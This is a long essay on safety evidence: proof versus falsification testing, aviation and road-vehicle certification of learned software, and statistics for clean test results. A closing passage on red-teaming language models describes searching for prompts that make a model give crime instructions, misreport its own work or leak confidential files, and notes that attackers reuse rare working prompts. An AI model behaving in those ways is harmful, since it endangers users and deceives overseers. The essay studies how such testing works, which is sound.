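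Any mistake in the formula also carries over to the proof. The 139 proofs about the ACAS Xu networks don't rule out near-collisions, because "the aircraft stay apart" was not one of the properties proved. Chip designers found that a proof can also be vacuous.

### Proving a model or testing the machine

The case for proof is strongest when failures are rare and severe. Few teams could find a near-collision that occurs once in 21 million random encounters, but a large fleet would eventually have one. For targets such as $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, Butler and Finelli's calculations rule out testing as the main evidence. With a proof, engineers can examine a list of assumptions one by one instead of asking how many tests are enough. A proof can also justify a high prior probability that a component is perfect. CompCert's record suggests that this confidence can be well founded. Aviation regulators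 accept proof in place of some tests.

Those who prefer to test the real machine can reply that systems fail where a proof's assumptions don't hold. In Bak and Tran's model, the aircraft turns instantly, its sensors are perfect and the other aircraft never manoeuvres. A flight test includes delays, noise and the compiled software whether or not anybody thought to model them. Perception errors contributed to the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, but perception is hard to specify formally, and engineers who have to omit it to make a proof possible may omit the part that fails. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were also outside the proofs. The computer scientist Donald Knuth made the same point in 1977 when he warned colleagues about a program he had "only proved" correct and not tried.

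I think whether to attempt a proof depends on where the main doubt lies. For a small controller with well-understood physics, the main doubt is about untested inputs, and a proof is worth attempting even if it fails, because the attempt on ACAS Xu produced near-collisions within a minute. For a car that drives by camera, the larger doubts are about perception and unforeseen situations, so a proof is more useful for a simple backup system that limits speed or triggers the brakes.

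Tests on the machine can check the proof's assumptions directly. If pilots take two seconds to follow an instruction, a proof that assumes they turn instantly doesn't apply to their aircraft, and the engineers have to redo it with the delay included.

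## Aviation certification: the weight given to testing and to proof

A regulator has to accept an aircraft maker's evidence before an aircraft may carry passengers, so the maker can't choose between proof and testing on engineering grounds alone. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both agencies start by considering the harm a failure could do.

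### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each failed, and put every outcome into one of five classes. The worst class is catastrophic, which for an airliner normally means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths. Regulators' guidance limits the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition to about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause such a condition.

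The figure comes from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore set a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, a round number chosen for convenience rather than counted, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives $10^{-9}$ per hour for each.

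Engineers can often show by calculation that hardware meets a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation doesn't work for software faults, because two computers that run the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. Testing can't confirm a rate of $10^{-9}$ either, because it would take billions of hours. Regulators therefore accept an assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developers have to work. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets the objectives for each level.

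| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 | statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 | statements and decisions |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 | statements |
| Minor | $10^{-3}$, for reference | D | 26 | none |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | none |

The level also depends on the kind of flying. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft even for a system that could cause loss of control.

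### Tests that come from requirements

Under DO-178C, testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code. A requirement might be that a warning must sound within one second if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Normal tests would include heights of 499 and 501 feet, with the gear up and with it down. Robustness tests would cover abnormal inputs, such as a missing altimeter signal or a negative height. Each test has an expected result that follows from the requirement.

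While these tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. It might show that no test reached a branch that silences the warning when the flaps are extended. The developers then have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, left in code that serves no purpose, or deliberately switched off that code for this aircraft. Coverage therefore checks the requirements as well as the tests, but a team that wrote a test merely to make the branch run would lose that check. In experiments by Gay and colleagues, tests generated for coverage often found fewer faults than random ones, which is another reason to start from the requirements.

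Developers also have to test the software on the computer that will fly, or on one they can show to be equivalent for the purpose. These tests can reveal problems with timing, memory and hardware that don't appear on a desktop machine.

### What a proof may replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use formal analysis for some objectives. Eder and colleagues note that it accepts model checking and theorem proving, among other methods. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property may be false, and the developers must justify every assumption.

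A proof can replace many reviews of requirements and design, as well as tests of whether the code meets its detailed requirements. If the proof is about source code, the developers also have to show that the proved property still holds after compilation. Without tests, they can't measure coverage, so they have to show by other means that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or leftover code. Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests for some A380 software before DO-333 existed.

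Proof can't replace the tests on the target computer, because only those check that the processor, the memory and the connections to other equipment behave as the proof assumes.

Eder and colleagues argue that complete test suites, like the one for their train controller, should count as a form of model checking. They also describe exhaustive suites, which detect every error but sometimes reject correct software. In certification, a false rejection takes extra time to resolve but doesn't let a fault through. The argument depends on access to the source code, which developers of safety-critical software have to make available for analysis anyway.

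### Where a clean falsification campaign could count

A falsification campaign has no place of its own among these objectives, but parts of it can contribute.

| Certification task | Contribution of a clean campaign |
|---|---|
| Checking that system requirements are right and achievable | useful supporting evidence, especially if the runs met the requirement's conditions |
| Testing the software against its requirements | individual runs can count if they trace to a requirement, have an expected result and use the final code |
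| Measuring code coverage | none from a model; runs of the final code can count if they are also valid requirement-based tests |
| Testing on the target computer | none from an ordinary simulation |
| Formal analysis under DO-333 | none, because a search that finds nothing isn't a sound proof |
| Giving the software a failure rate | none |

Eder and colleagues point out that developers have to show why a simulated environment is a trustworthy replica before its tests can earn certification credit. On the AT1 problem, a regulator would want evidence that the simulated car's speed is realistic before considering any of the 1,500 runs.

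Developers may also have to qualify the search tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An engineer can easily verify a counterexample by running the input again, but verifying that a search was thorough is much harder. A team could therefore use an unqualified language model to look for violations, but would probably need more evidence about the tool if it wanted credit for finding none.

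### Why learned components fit badly

Conventional certification follows a chain from aircraft requirements down to lines of code, and a reviewer can check each step. The FAA writes that learning breaks this chain. A designer can require a network to recognise a runway, but can't derive the value of any of its thousands of weights from that requirement. The weights are the detailed design, and the training data determined their values.

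Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they note that a single test can give 100 per cent structural coverage of a network. I think the main loss is that coverage no longer helps engineers find missing requirements. The branch that silenced the warning was visible because no test had reached its code. A network can learn an equally unwanted exception, for example from a few mislabelled images, without any unexecuted code to reveal it.

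The FAA is exploring a framework, developed with NASA, that replaces detailed objectives with three overarching properties. *Intent* means that the requirements describe what people want, *correctness* means that the system meets them, and *innocuity* means that the rest of its behaviour does no unacceptable harm. The agency considers innocuity the hardest to establish for AI. A falsification campaign that finds no violation is evidence of correctness for one formula. It bears on innocuity only if someone has expressed the possible harm as a formula and searched for it.

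### Operational domains and generalization bounds

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of objectives for data, training and the finished model. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's early explanation that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on operational data the model has never seen. Developers therefore have to define the range of conditions in which the component may operate (its operational design domain) and show that their data represent it.

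For a camera that finds runways, the domain might include runway width, distance, approach angle, sun position and visibility. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rigorous way to characterise such domains. A falsification campaign would be most useful to a certifier if its parameter ranges matched the declared domain. If the domain allows a low sun but the simulator always puts the sun overhead, the campaign does not test the claim in low-sun conditions.

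Good average performance can hide poor performance in part of the domain. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. Suppose it errs on 20 per cent of readings in a group that makes up 2 per cent of pilots, and on 0.1 per cent of readings from everyone else. Its overall error rate would be only 0.5 per cent. The FAA expects the designer to show that the system works for all pilots, which requires separate results for such groups.

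EASA's concept paper also has an objective, LM-04, for quantified generalization bounds. A generalization bound limits the error rate on new data from the same distribution. If a frozen model makes errors on a fraction $\hat r$ of $n$ independent test examples that played no part in training, a standard bound on its true error rate $r$ at 95 per cent confidence is

$$r \le \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} .$$

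With 10,000 examples, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. A network that was wrong on 1 per cent of them therefore has a true error rate of at most 2.2 per cent.

A bound based on the training examples has to allow for the fact that training chose the weights to fit them. For a small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, there are $2^{8000}$ possible sets of weights, and the added term becomes

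$$\sqrt{\frac{8000 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}} .$$

This is 53 percentage points with 10,000 examples and still 5.3 points with a million. Sharper methods exist, but the example shows why a separate test set is so valuable.

Even the better bound is far from the targets for aircraft. Suppose a network makes one decision per second and any wrong decision causes a major failure. To meet the limit of $10^{-5}$ per hour, it can err at most about once in 360 million decisions. Demonstrating that rate would take over a billion independent test examples without an error. Real systems can smooth out single errors or catch them with a monitor, but developers then need evidence about how errors cluster over time.

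Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence under LM-04 as showing that the model "will not fail under new inputs". A statistical bound can't show that, because it permits rare failures. A guided search is better suited to finding those failures.

### Formal methods and simulation

EASA's framework allows formal methods but doesn't rely on them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors, automatic generation of test data and formal analysis of networks among the methods the agency is exploring to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes to use. This gives developers flexibility, but they can't know in advance whether a particular proof or test campaign will be enough.

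In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Sensitivity shows how search and proof differ. Searching for the input where a small change has the greatest effect gives a lower bound on the worst-case sensitivity, because a worse input may exist, while a sound proof gives an upper bound. If the search finds a sensitivity of 3 and the proof gives a bound of 4, an engineer knows the worst case fairly well, but a bound of 4,000 would leave it very uncertain.

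The FAA's roadmap also includes plans for research into formal and numerical methods and into black-box testing of whole systems. It proposes an industry standard for validating black-box algorithms, to be used for learned systems where that approach is adequate. Falsification would fit most naturally into this standard, but the roadmap gives no date for it.

Simulated tests of a network have another weakness, because converting the network for the aircraft's computer can change its outputs. EASA's objective LM-06 requires developers to document each conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model. A campaign that finds no failures in the original network is therefore weak evidence about the converted one until the team has compared the two, preferably on the runs with the lowest robustness.

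### The rules in late 2026

None of the documents written specifically for machine learning yet provides a complete route to certification for the most critical functions.

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | published March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | published 3 June 2026 for comment | adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
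| EASA's proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 | published 10 November 2025 | general specifications for trustworthy AI |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | published July 2024 | principles and plans, no detailed rules |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft | supervised learning before deployment, up to level C |

Comments on the proposed Issue 3 closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). The amendment responds to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

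For each project, the applicant and the FAA agree on the necessary evidence and record it in an issue paper. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) still tells applicants who plan to use machine learning to coordinate with the agency and warns that they may need such a paper. The roadmap had set early 2026 as the date for position papers on particular uses. On 28 September, the agency's page for *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

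ED-324, which the American body SAE publishes as ARP6983, is supposed to give both regulators a common standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the drafting committee, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the target as 31 December 2026.

The first issue will exclude components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It will also exclude reinforcement learning, including the kind of controller that Song and colleagues tested with falsification tools. EUROCAE plans a report in June 2027 on the gaps for reinforcement learning. EASA also will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA will not lower a component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system.

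### Projects that have tried it

Of the projects Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, the furthest along is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because a bad recommendation has minor consequences and the pilot decides whether to follow it, which puts the function at level D.

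Collins described the network, its operational domain, and its training data and procedure to the FAA, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on a method of compliance, which an approved issue paper records. The project shows that the existing process can accommodate a learned component. It is a weak precedent for a flight controller, because level D has no code-coverage objective to replace and tolerates far more frequent failures.

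EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean have jointly studied networks for harder functions: finding a runway in camera images (2020) and detecting other aircraft (2021). The studies' main result was a development process, not an approved product. The process is W-shaped, with one V running from requirements through data and training to checks of the trained model, and another from implementation to checks of the finished system. EASA's concept paper and the draft of ED-324 both adopted the idea.

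A 2023 study by EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. The properties examined included stability, meaning that small changes in the sensor readings change the estimate only slightly, and monotonicity, for example that signs of greater wear don't lengthen the predicted life. The study found that formal tools can support several learning-assurance objectives, though larger networks and input ranges are harder for them to handle. Such properties are well suited to proof because engineers can state them without defining what a worn bearing looks like in the data. Proving them doesn't establish that the estimate is accurate, since a network that always predicted 500 hours would satisfy both.

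### Whether a good process makes software safe

Critics of this system object that meeting process objectives doesn't yield a failure probability. For example, the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of 100 from level B to level A, but DO-178C adds only two objectives (MC/DC and a check on code that the compiler adds) and requires independent verification for more of the others. Nobody has shown that these changes make software a hundred times more reliable.

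DO-178C states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate and that safety assessments cannot use it as one. Critics can reply that a gap remains, because engineers calculate the probability of hardware failures to nine decimal places and then leave software out of the sum.

The defence rests mainly on the service record. The FAA credits aviation's safety to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and managing risks in service. Certified software has flown for a very long time, and accidents in which the code failed to meet its requirements are very rare. But even a perfect record for one aircraft type would not be enough to show that the target had been met. If the A320 series' 62 million flights up to 2014 lasted two hours each and software caused no accident in any of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the accident rate of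 $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which is 24 times the target for a single failure condition.

The record also can't show which parts of the process are responsible for it. Redundant systems, trained pilots and prompt repairs after incidents all prevent accidents, whatever the quality of the code. DO-178C starts from the requirements that the system's designers supply, so a flawed safety assessment can go undetected. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the software that pushed the nose down worked as specified, but its designers had let it act on a single sensor and had underestimated the hazard.

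I find the defence convincing as a reason for high prior confidence in conventional software. Conservative Bayesian inference requires a prior probability that the program is perfect, and the record of similar programs built to the same standard is the right kind of evidence for it. That evidence can be strong without supporting any exact failure rate.

The same argument doesn't yet work for learned components, because they have no comparable record and the process that produced the existing record doesn't fit them. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* was written to explain why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) concludes that assurance and certification still need significant advances.

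The old dispute has therefore resumed in the drafting of ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on development processes and wants more evaluation of the deployed model. The drafting committee replies in its presentation that the standard is performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors. If the FAA's view prevails, direct tests of the finished component will carry more weight, and a well-documented falsification campaign could become a regular part of the evidence.

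Both regulators want experience with less critical functions first. Suppose that 100 airliners each used the cruise-altitude function for 3,000 hours a year. After ten years without a harmful recommendation, the rule of three would give an upper bound of $10^{-6}$ per hour on the rate of harmful recommendations. That bound would meet the limit for a major failure but not for a hazardous one, and it would apply only to that network in the conditions those aircraft had flown in.

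## Road-vehicle regulation: scenario tests inside a wider safety argument

Road regulators can't start with learned components whose failures do little harm, as aviation regulators are doing, because learned software in driverless cars usually helps detect people and decide when to brake. They therefore treat tests that find no failures as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.

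### The six pillars

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, developed the method that most of these rules follow. A group that began in 2018 is responsible for the work, according to DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a paper from the French transport ministry. In June 2021 the forum adopted a master document as a reference for its other groups, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021). ASAM's *Testing and type approval* lists six elements of the method, which correspond roughly to the four inferences between a clean result and a claim of safety.

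| Pillar | Inference it mainly supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | from the parameter space to situations in use | situations nobody listed |
| Simulation | from tested inputs to the rest of the parameter space | errors in the simulator |
| Track test | from the simulator to the vehicle | all but a few staged cases |
| Road test | from listed scenarios to ordinary traffic | rare events |
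| Audit of the safety case and the company | from the formula to what people mean by "safe" | mistakes the auditors share with the company |
| In-service monitoring | checks all four after release | harm that comes before the correction |

One scenario is a car cutting in from the next lane. The catalogue gives ranges for its speed and distance, and a search runs thousands of combinations in simulation. Engineers repeat on a track the tests that the vehicle only narrowly passed, then drive on public roads to see whether real drivers stay within the catalogue's ranges. Auditors examine whether the required distance was sensible, and monitoring records how many cut-ins were more extreme than assumed.

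The University of York's safety guidance concludes that some tests with the real vehicle will always be necessary, because simulated tests are less suited to unforeseen conditions.

### The European Union's rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is in force, with amendments that took effect on 24 March 2026. It covers vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or while parking.

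Some of its requirements are precise enough for a falsification tool. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision when the time to collision at that moment is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ the braking rate, $\rho$ the delay before braking starts and $\tau$ the time it takes to reach full strength. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation sets these at 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 40 kilometres per hour, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 13 metres. A collision that began with a gap of 10 metres would not violate this requirement, so a clean campaign covers only the cut-ins that the formula treats as avoidable.

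The approval authority chooses the combinations of test parameters and must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so approval can't rest on simulation alone. The manufacturer must show separately that the vehicle stays under control in untested conditions. This requirement matters because a few tests near the threshold would represent the easier cases only if the autopilot were consistent, and Li and colleagues found several autopilots that weren't.

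The manufacturer also sets an overall acceptance criterion, for which the regulation gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in 250 million miles, less than half the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this figure through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Authorities approve vehicles long before that, based on the documents, audits and tests. Under the regulation, the remaining risk is then "deemed to be acceptable for the entry into service", and the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

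After release, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and significant newly discovered scenarios within a month. It must also show in a yearly report that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the pre-release assessment, so service data can contradict a prediction based on the clean result.

Small-series approval, which exempts these vehicles from some other rules, has limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, first for automated valet parking at up to 30 kilometres per hour. In this use, the vehicle must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp.

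The definition of that object is a weak point. The object is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. Passing the tests is therefore no evidence of how the system would respond to a smaller person, such as a crawling child, although the ban on collisions still covers that child. The authority may add tests, and an assessor would do well to ask for one with a smaller object.

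### What simulated results need before they count

Under the 2022 regulation, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must submit a "simulation handbook" that covers the whole chain of models and tools. The handbook must compare simulated and physical results, such as detection rates, vehicle positions and the moment braking starts. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test.

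The handbook must also state the scenarios used for validation and their parameter limits. The assessment then defines an "envelope" within which the simulator may support approval. The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the input data and in the model's parameters and structure, works out the combined effect on the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary.

Suppose a manufacturer has validated its simulator in dry daylight for pedestrians who walk at 3 to 6 kilometres per hour, and the uncertainty in the closest distance is 0.6 metres. A campaign finds no violation, but its lowest margin is 0.4 metres. The uncertainty is larger than that margin, so that test can't count as a pass. If the campaign also included pedestrians running at 10 kilometres per hour, those tests would fall outside the validated range, and the manufacturer would have to extend the validation or do the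 tests physically.

Other provisions help an assessor reproduce a campaign. The manufacturer must store every simulator version that produced data for approval and be able to repeat runs of a model that contains randomness. It must also conduct what amounts to a falsification campaign against the simulator, by searching the simulator's own parameter space for combinations that make it behave unrealistically.

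These rules address the errors measured in comparisons of simulators with real vehicles, but they set no numerical standard of accuracy. The authority may check the simulator with physical tests but doesn't have to, and it isn't allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own. Much therefore depends on how closely the authority reads the handbook.

### The United Nations regulation

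The World Forum adopted two further texts in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States.

Regulation 185 isn't yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Guidance on interpreting the regulation was still under review in September, and the forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

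In March, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Under the paragraphs on testing quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to judge coverage of the operational design domain, and assessors check whether simulation, track and road tests together provide enough coverage.

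The quoted paragraphs give no coverage target. A manufacturer that divides its domain into 200 coarse cells will reach 100 per cent coverage far sooner than one that uses 20,000, so the assessor has to judge the coverage measure before relying on the percentage. Representative driving is one of the few ways to meet scenarios that nobody listed, so Foretellix, which sells coverage software, goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence.

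GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April the engineering body SAE proposed letting assessors name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Such a test could strengthen the evidence from a campaign that found no failures more than thousands of extra runs would, because the assessor didn't choose the campaign's parameters.

### Safety cases and numerical criteria

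The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard requires an independently assessed safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. It also lists many hazards and pitfalls that the developer must either address or justify leaving out.

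It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds for checking whether a claim still holds. A hypothetical safety case for pedestrian crossings might use a falsification campaign that found no failures as follows.

| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator after release |
|---|---|---|
| No crossing within the stated ranges leads to a collision | clean search, random sample without a failure, share of planted faults found | near misses within the ranges |
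| The ranges include the crossings the car will meet | recorded walking speeds and routes | crossings outside the ranges |
| The simulator overstates distances by at most 0.5 metres | paired track runs | differences between logged and re-simulated distances |
| A distance of 2.5 metres is enough | review of injuries and pedestrians' reactions | pedestrians who jump back at larger distances |

The search that found no failures appears in only one of the four rows. If pedestrians repeatedly cross faster than the assumed maximum, the second claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument, even if the car hasn't hit anyone.

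Under ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive a validation target from it. The standard doesn't prescribe one figure for all vehicles. A developer can, for instance, start from accident statistics and require the new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

The target is often easier to test than the criterion itself, because most errors don't hurt anyone. Let $A$ be the acceptable rate of serious injuries from unnecessary hard braking. An injury requires a vehicle close behind (probability $P_E$), a driver who fails to avoid the collision ($P_C$) and a collision severe enough to injure someone ($P_S$). The acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is then

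$$R = \frac{A}{P_E\,P_C\,P_S}.$$

With illustrative values of $A = 10^{-8}$ per hour, $P_E = 0.1$, $P_C = 0.2$ and $P_S = 0.02$, $R$ is one event in 40,000 hours. By the rule of three, 120,000 representative hours without such an event would support the claim. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day could complete those hours in four months, whereas testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours.

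The required distance is shorter only because of the three probabilities, so they need evidence as good as the driving data. Their values can also depend on the fault. If reflections from nearby vehicles trigger the braking, it will happen mostly in dense traffic, where the chance of a vehicle close behind might be 0.6 instead of 0.1. The required distance would then be six times as long.

### Self-certification in the United States

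No federal authority approves a car before sale in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mainly concern equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA intervenes through investigations and recalls. A clean falsification campaign therefore has no formal role in federal approval. Some states require permits, however, and a company may later need its test records to answer an investigation.

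Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. In 2026, the agency asked for approval to continue the reporting for three years with streamlined requirements. Consumer Reports (2026) wants the reports to include miles driven so that crash rates can be calculated. Without mileage, twenty crashes in one million miles would look the same as twenty in fifty million.

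The United States helped draft the global regulation but doesn't have to adopt all of it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can incorporate parts of the text or give written notice of why it can't. Consumer Reports supports the safety-case approach but warns that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". A developer could then present a campaign that found no failures within ranges it had chosen itself, without any outsider checking what those ranges left out.

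### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising automated vehicles before use and regulating them afterwards. Its safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or for their use to make roads safer overall. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

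A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as the average, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would become 550 million. However, nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

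The UN draft used nearly the same phrase, and Consumer Reports objects that it is insufficient without objective criteria. One solution is to define a model driver, as UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping does with a driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. Testers can then search for collisions that this driver would have avoided. But the model only covers reactions to danger, and a careful driver also slows down near a school before any child appears. A car could therefore match the model in every simulated emergency and still approach a school too fast.

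### Who bears the remaining risk

Supporters of monitoring can point out that no affordable test before release can demonstrate a rate as low as $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. A regulator that insisted on such a demonstration would therefore keep every driverless car off the road, including those that would save lives. Waymo's lower injury rates suggest that some driverless cars could do so. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, accordingly treats the new rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

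Critics reply that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part in the remaining test, yet bear some of the risk while the company collects the revenue and much of the data. Monitoring also corrects a fault only after it has appeared, sometimes by injuring someone.

The harm a fault causes before it is repaired depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose an undiscovered fault injures an average of one person per million hours of driving, and the company needs 30 days after the first injury to diagnose and repair it. If 1,500 cars each drive ten hours a day, the first injury takes about 67 days on average, and the expected number of further injuries before the repair is 0.45. With 100,000 cars, the first injury comes after about a day on average, and the expected number of further injuries is 30.

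The critics' objection is therefore strongest against rapid expansion. A regulator can answer much of it by limiting the first fleets, requiring reports of near misses as well as injuries, and deciding in advance which results would lead it to suspend operation. The European limit of 1,500 registrations has some of this effect, although it came from the rules on exemptions. With the same daily use, a first fleet of that size would drive 5.5 million hours in a year. If nobody died, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the death rate of about $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. That is still more than five times the indicative criterion, so a year without deaths would justify a larger fleet but not the removal of all limits on its size.

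## Red-teaming of AI models: reading a clean result in the same way

Red-teaming an AI model means searching for inputs that make it behave in prohibited ways. For a language model, which writes text in response to a prompt, this behavior might be giving instructions for a crime, giving a false account of its own work or releasing a confidential file. People write the test prompts by hand or have another language model generate them. Red-teaming applies falsification to a different kind of system, and a clean result leaves the same four inferences open.

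| Inference | Car or aircraft | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| From tests to the whole test space | from simulated inputs to all parameter values | from the prompts tried to all prompts |
| From the test space to use | from the chosen parameters to real traffic | from the tested uses to what people ask for |
| From the test setting to the real one | from the simulator to the machine | from a test with imitation tools and files to a live service |
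| From the rule to its purpose | from the formula to safety | from the grader's rule to actual harm |

### A search without a robustness value

An engineer who sees a robustness of +0.42 on AT1 knows that a violation may be close. Testers of language models have no agreed measure of this kind, because they can't tell from a refusal how close the model came to complying. They can use the probability of a harmful answer instead, but often have to estimate it from many answers to the same prompt. A language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time.

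Attackers also read the model's refusals and change their approach, whereas pedestrians don't study a car's software for weaknesses.

The tested system can also change soon after the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The median variation in these rates was larger while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes in how people use the model and in the developer's standing instructions to it may explain this, and either can make an earlier clean result out of date.

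### What 10,000 clean queries permit

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 queries at random from real use and finds no harmful answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At one billion a day, that limit still permits about 300,000 failures daily. Lowering it to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean queries. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider ordinary sampling prohibitively expensive even for confirming a reliability of 99.999 per cent, which takes 300,000 clean queries by the same rule.

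The calculation also assumes that the grader, usually another language model, detects every harmful answer. If it detects only 60 per cent of them, the limit rises to 5 in 10,000, or 500,000 failures a day.

None of these figures gives an upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately. If one prompt in a billion reliably produces a harmful answer, 10,000 random queries will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

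### One prompt, many answers

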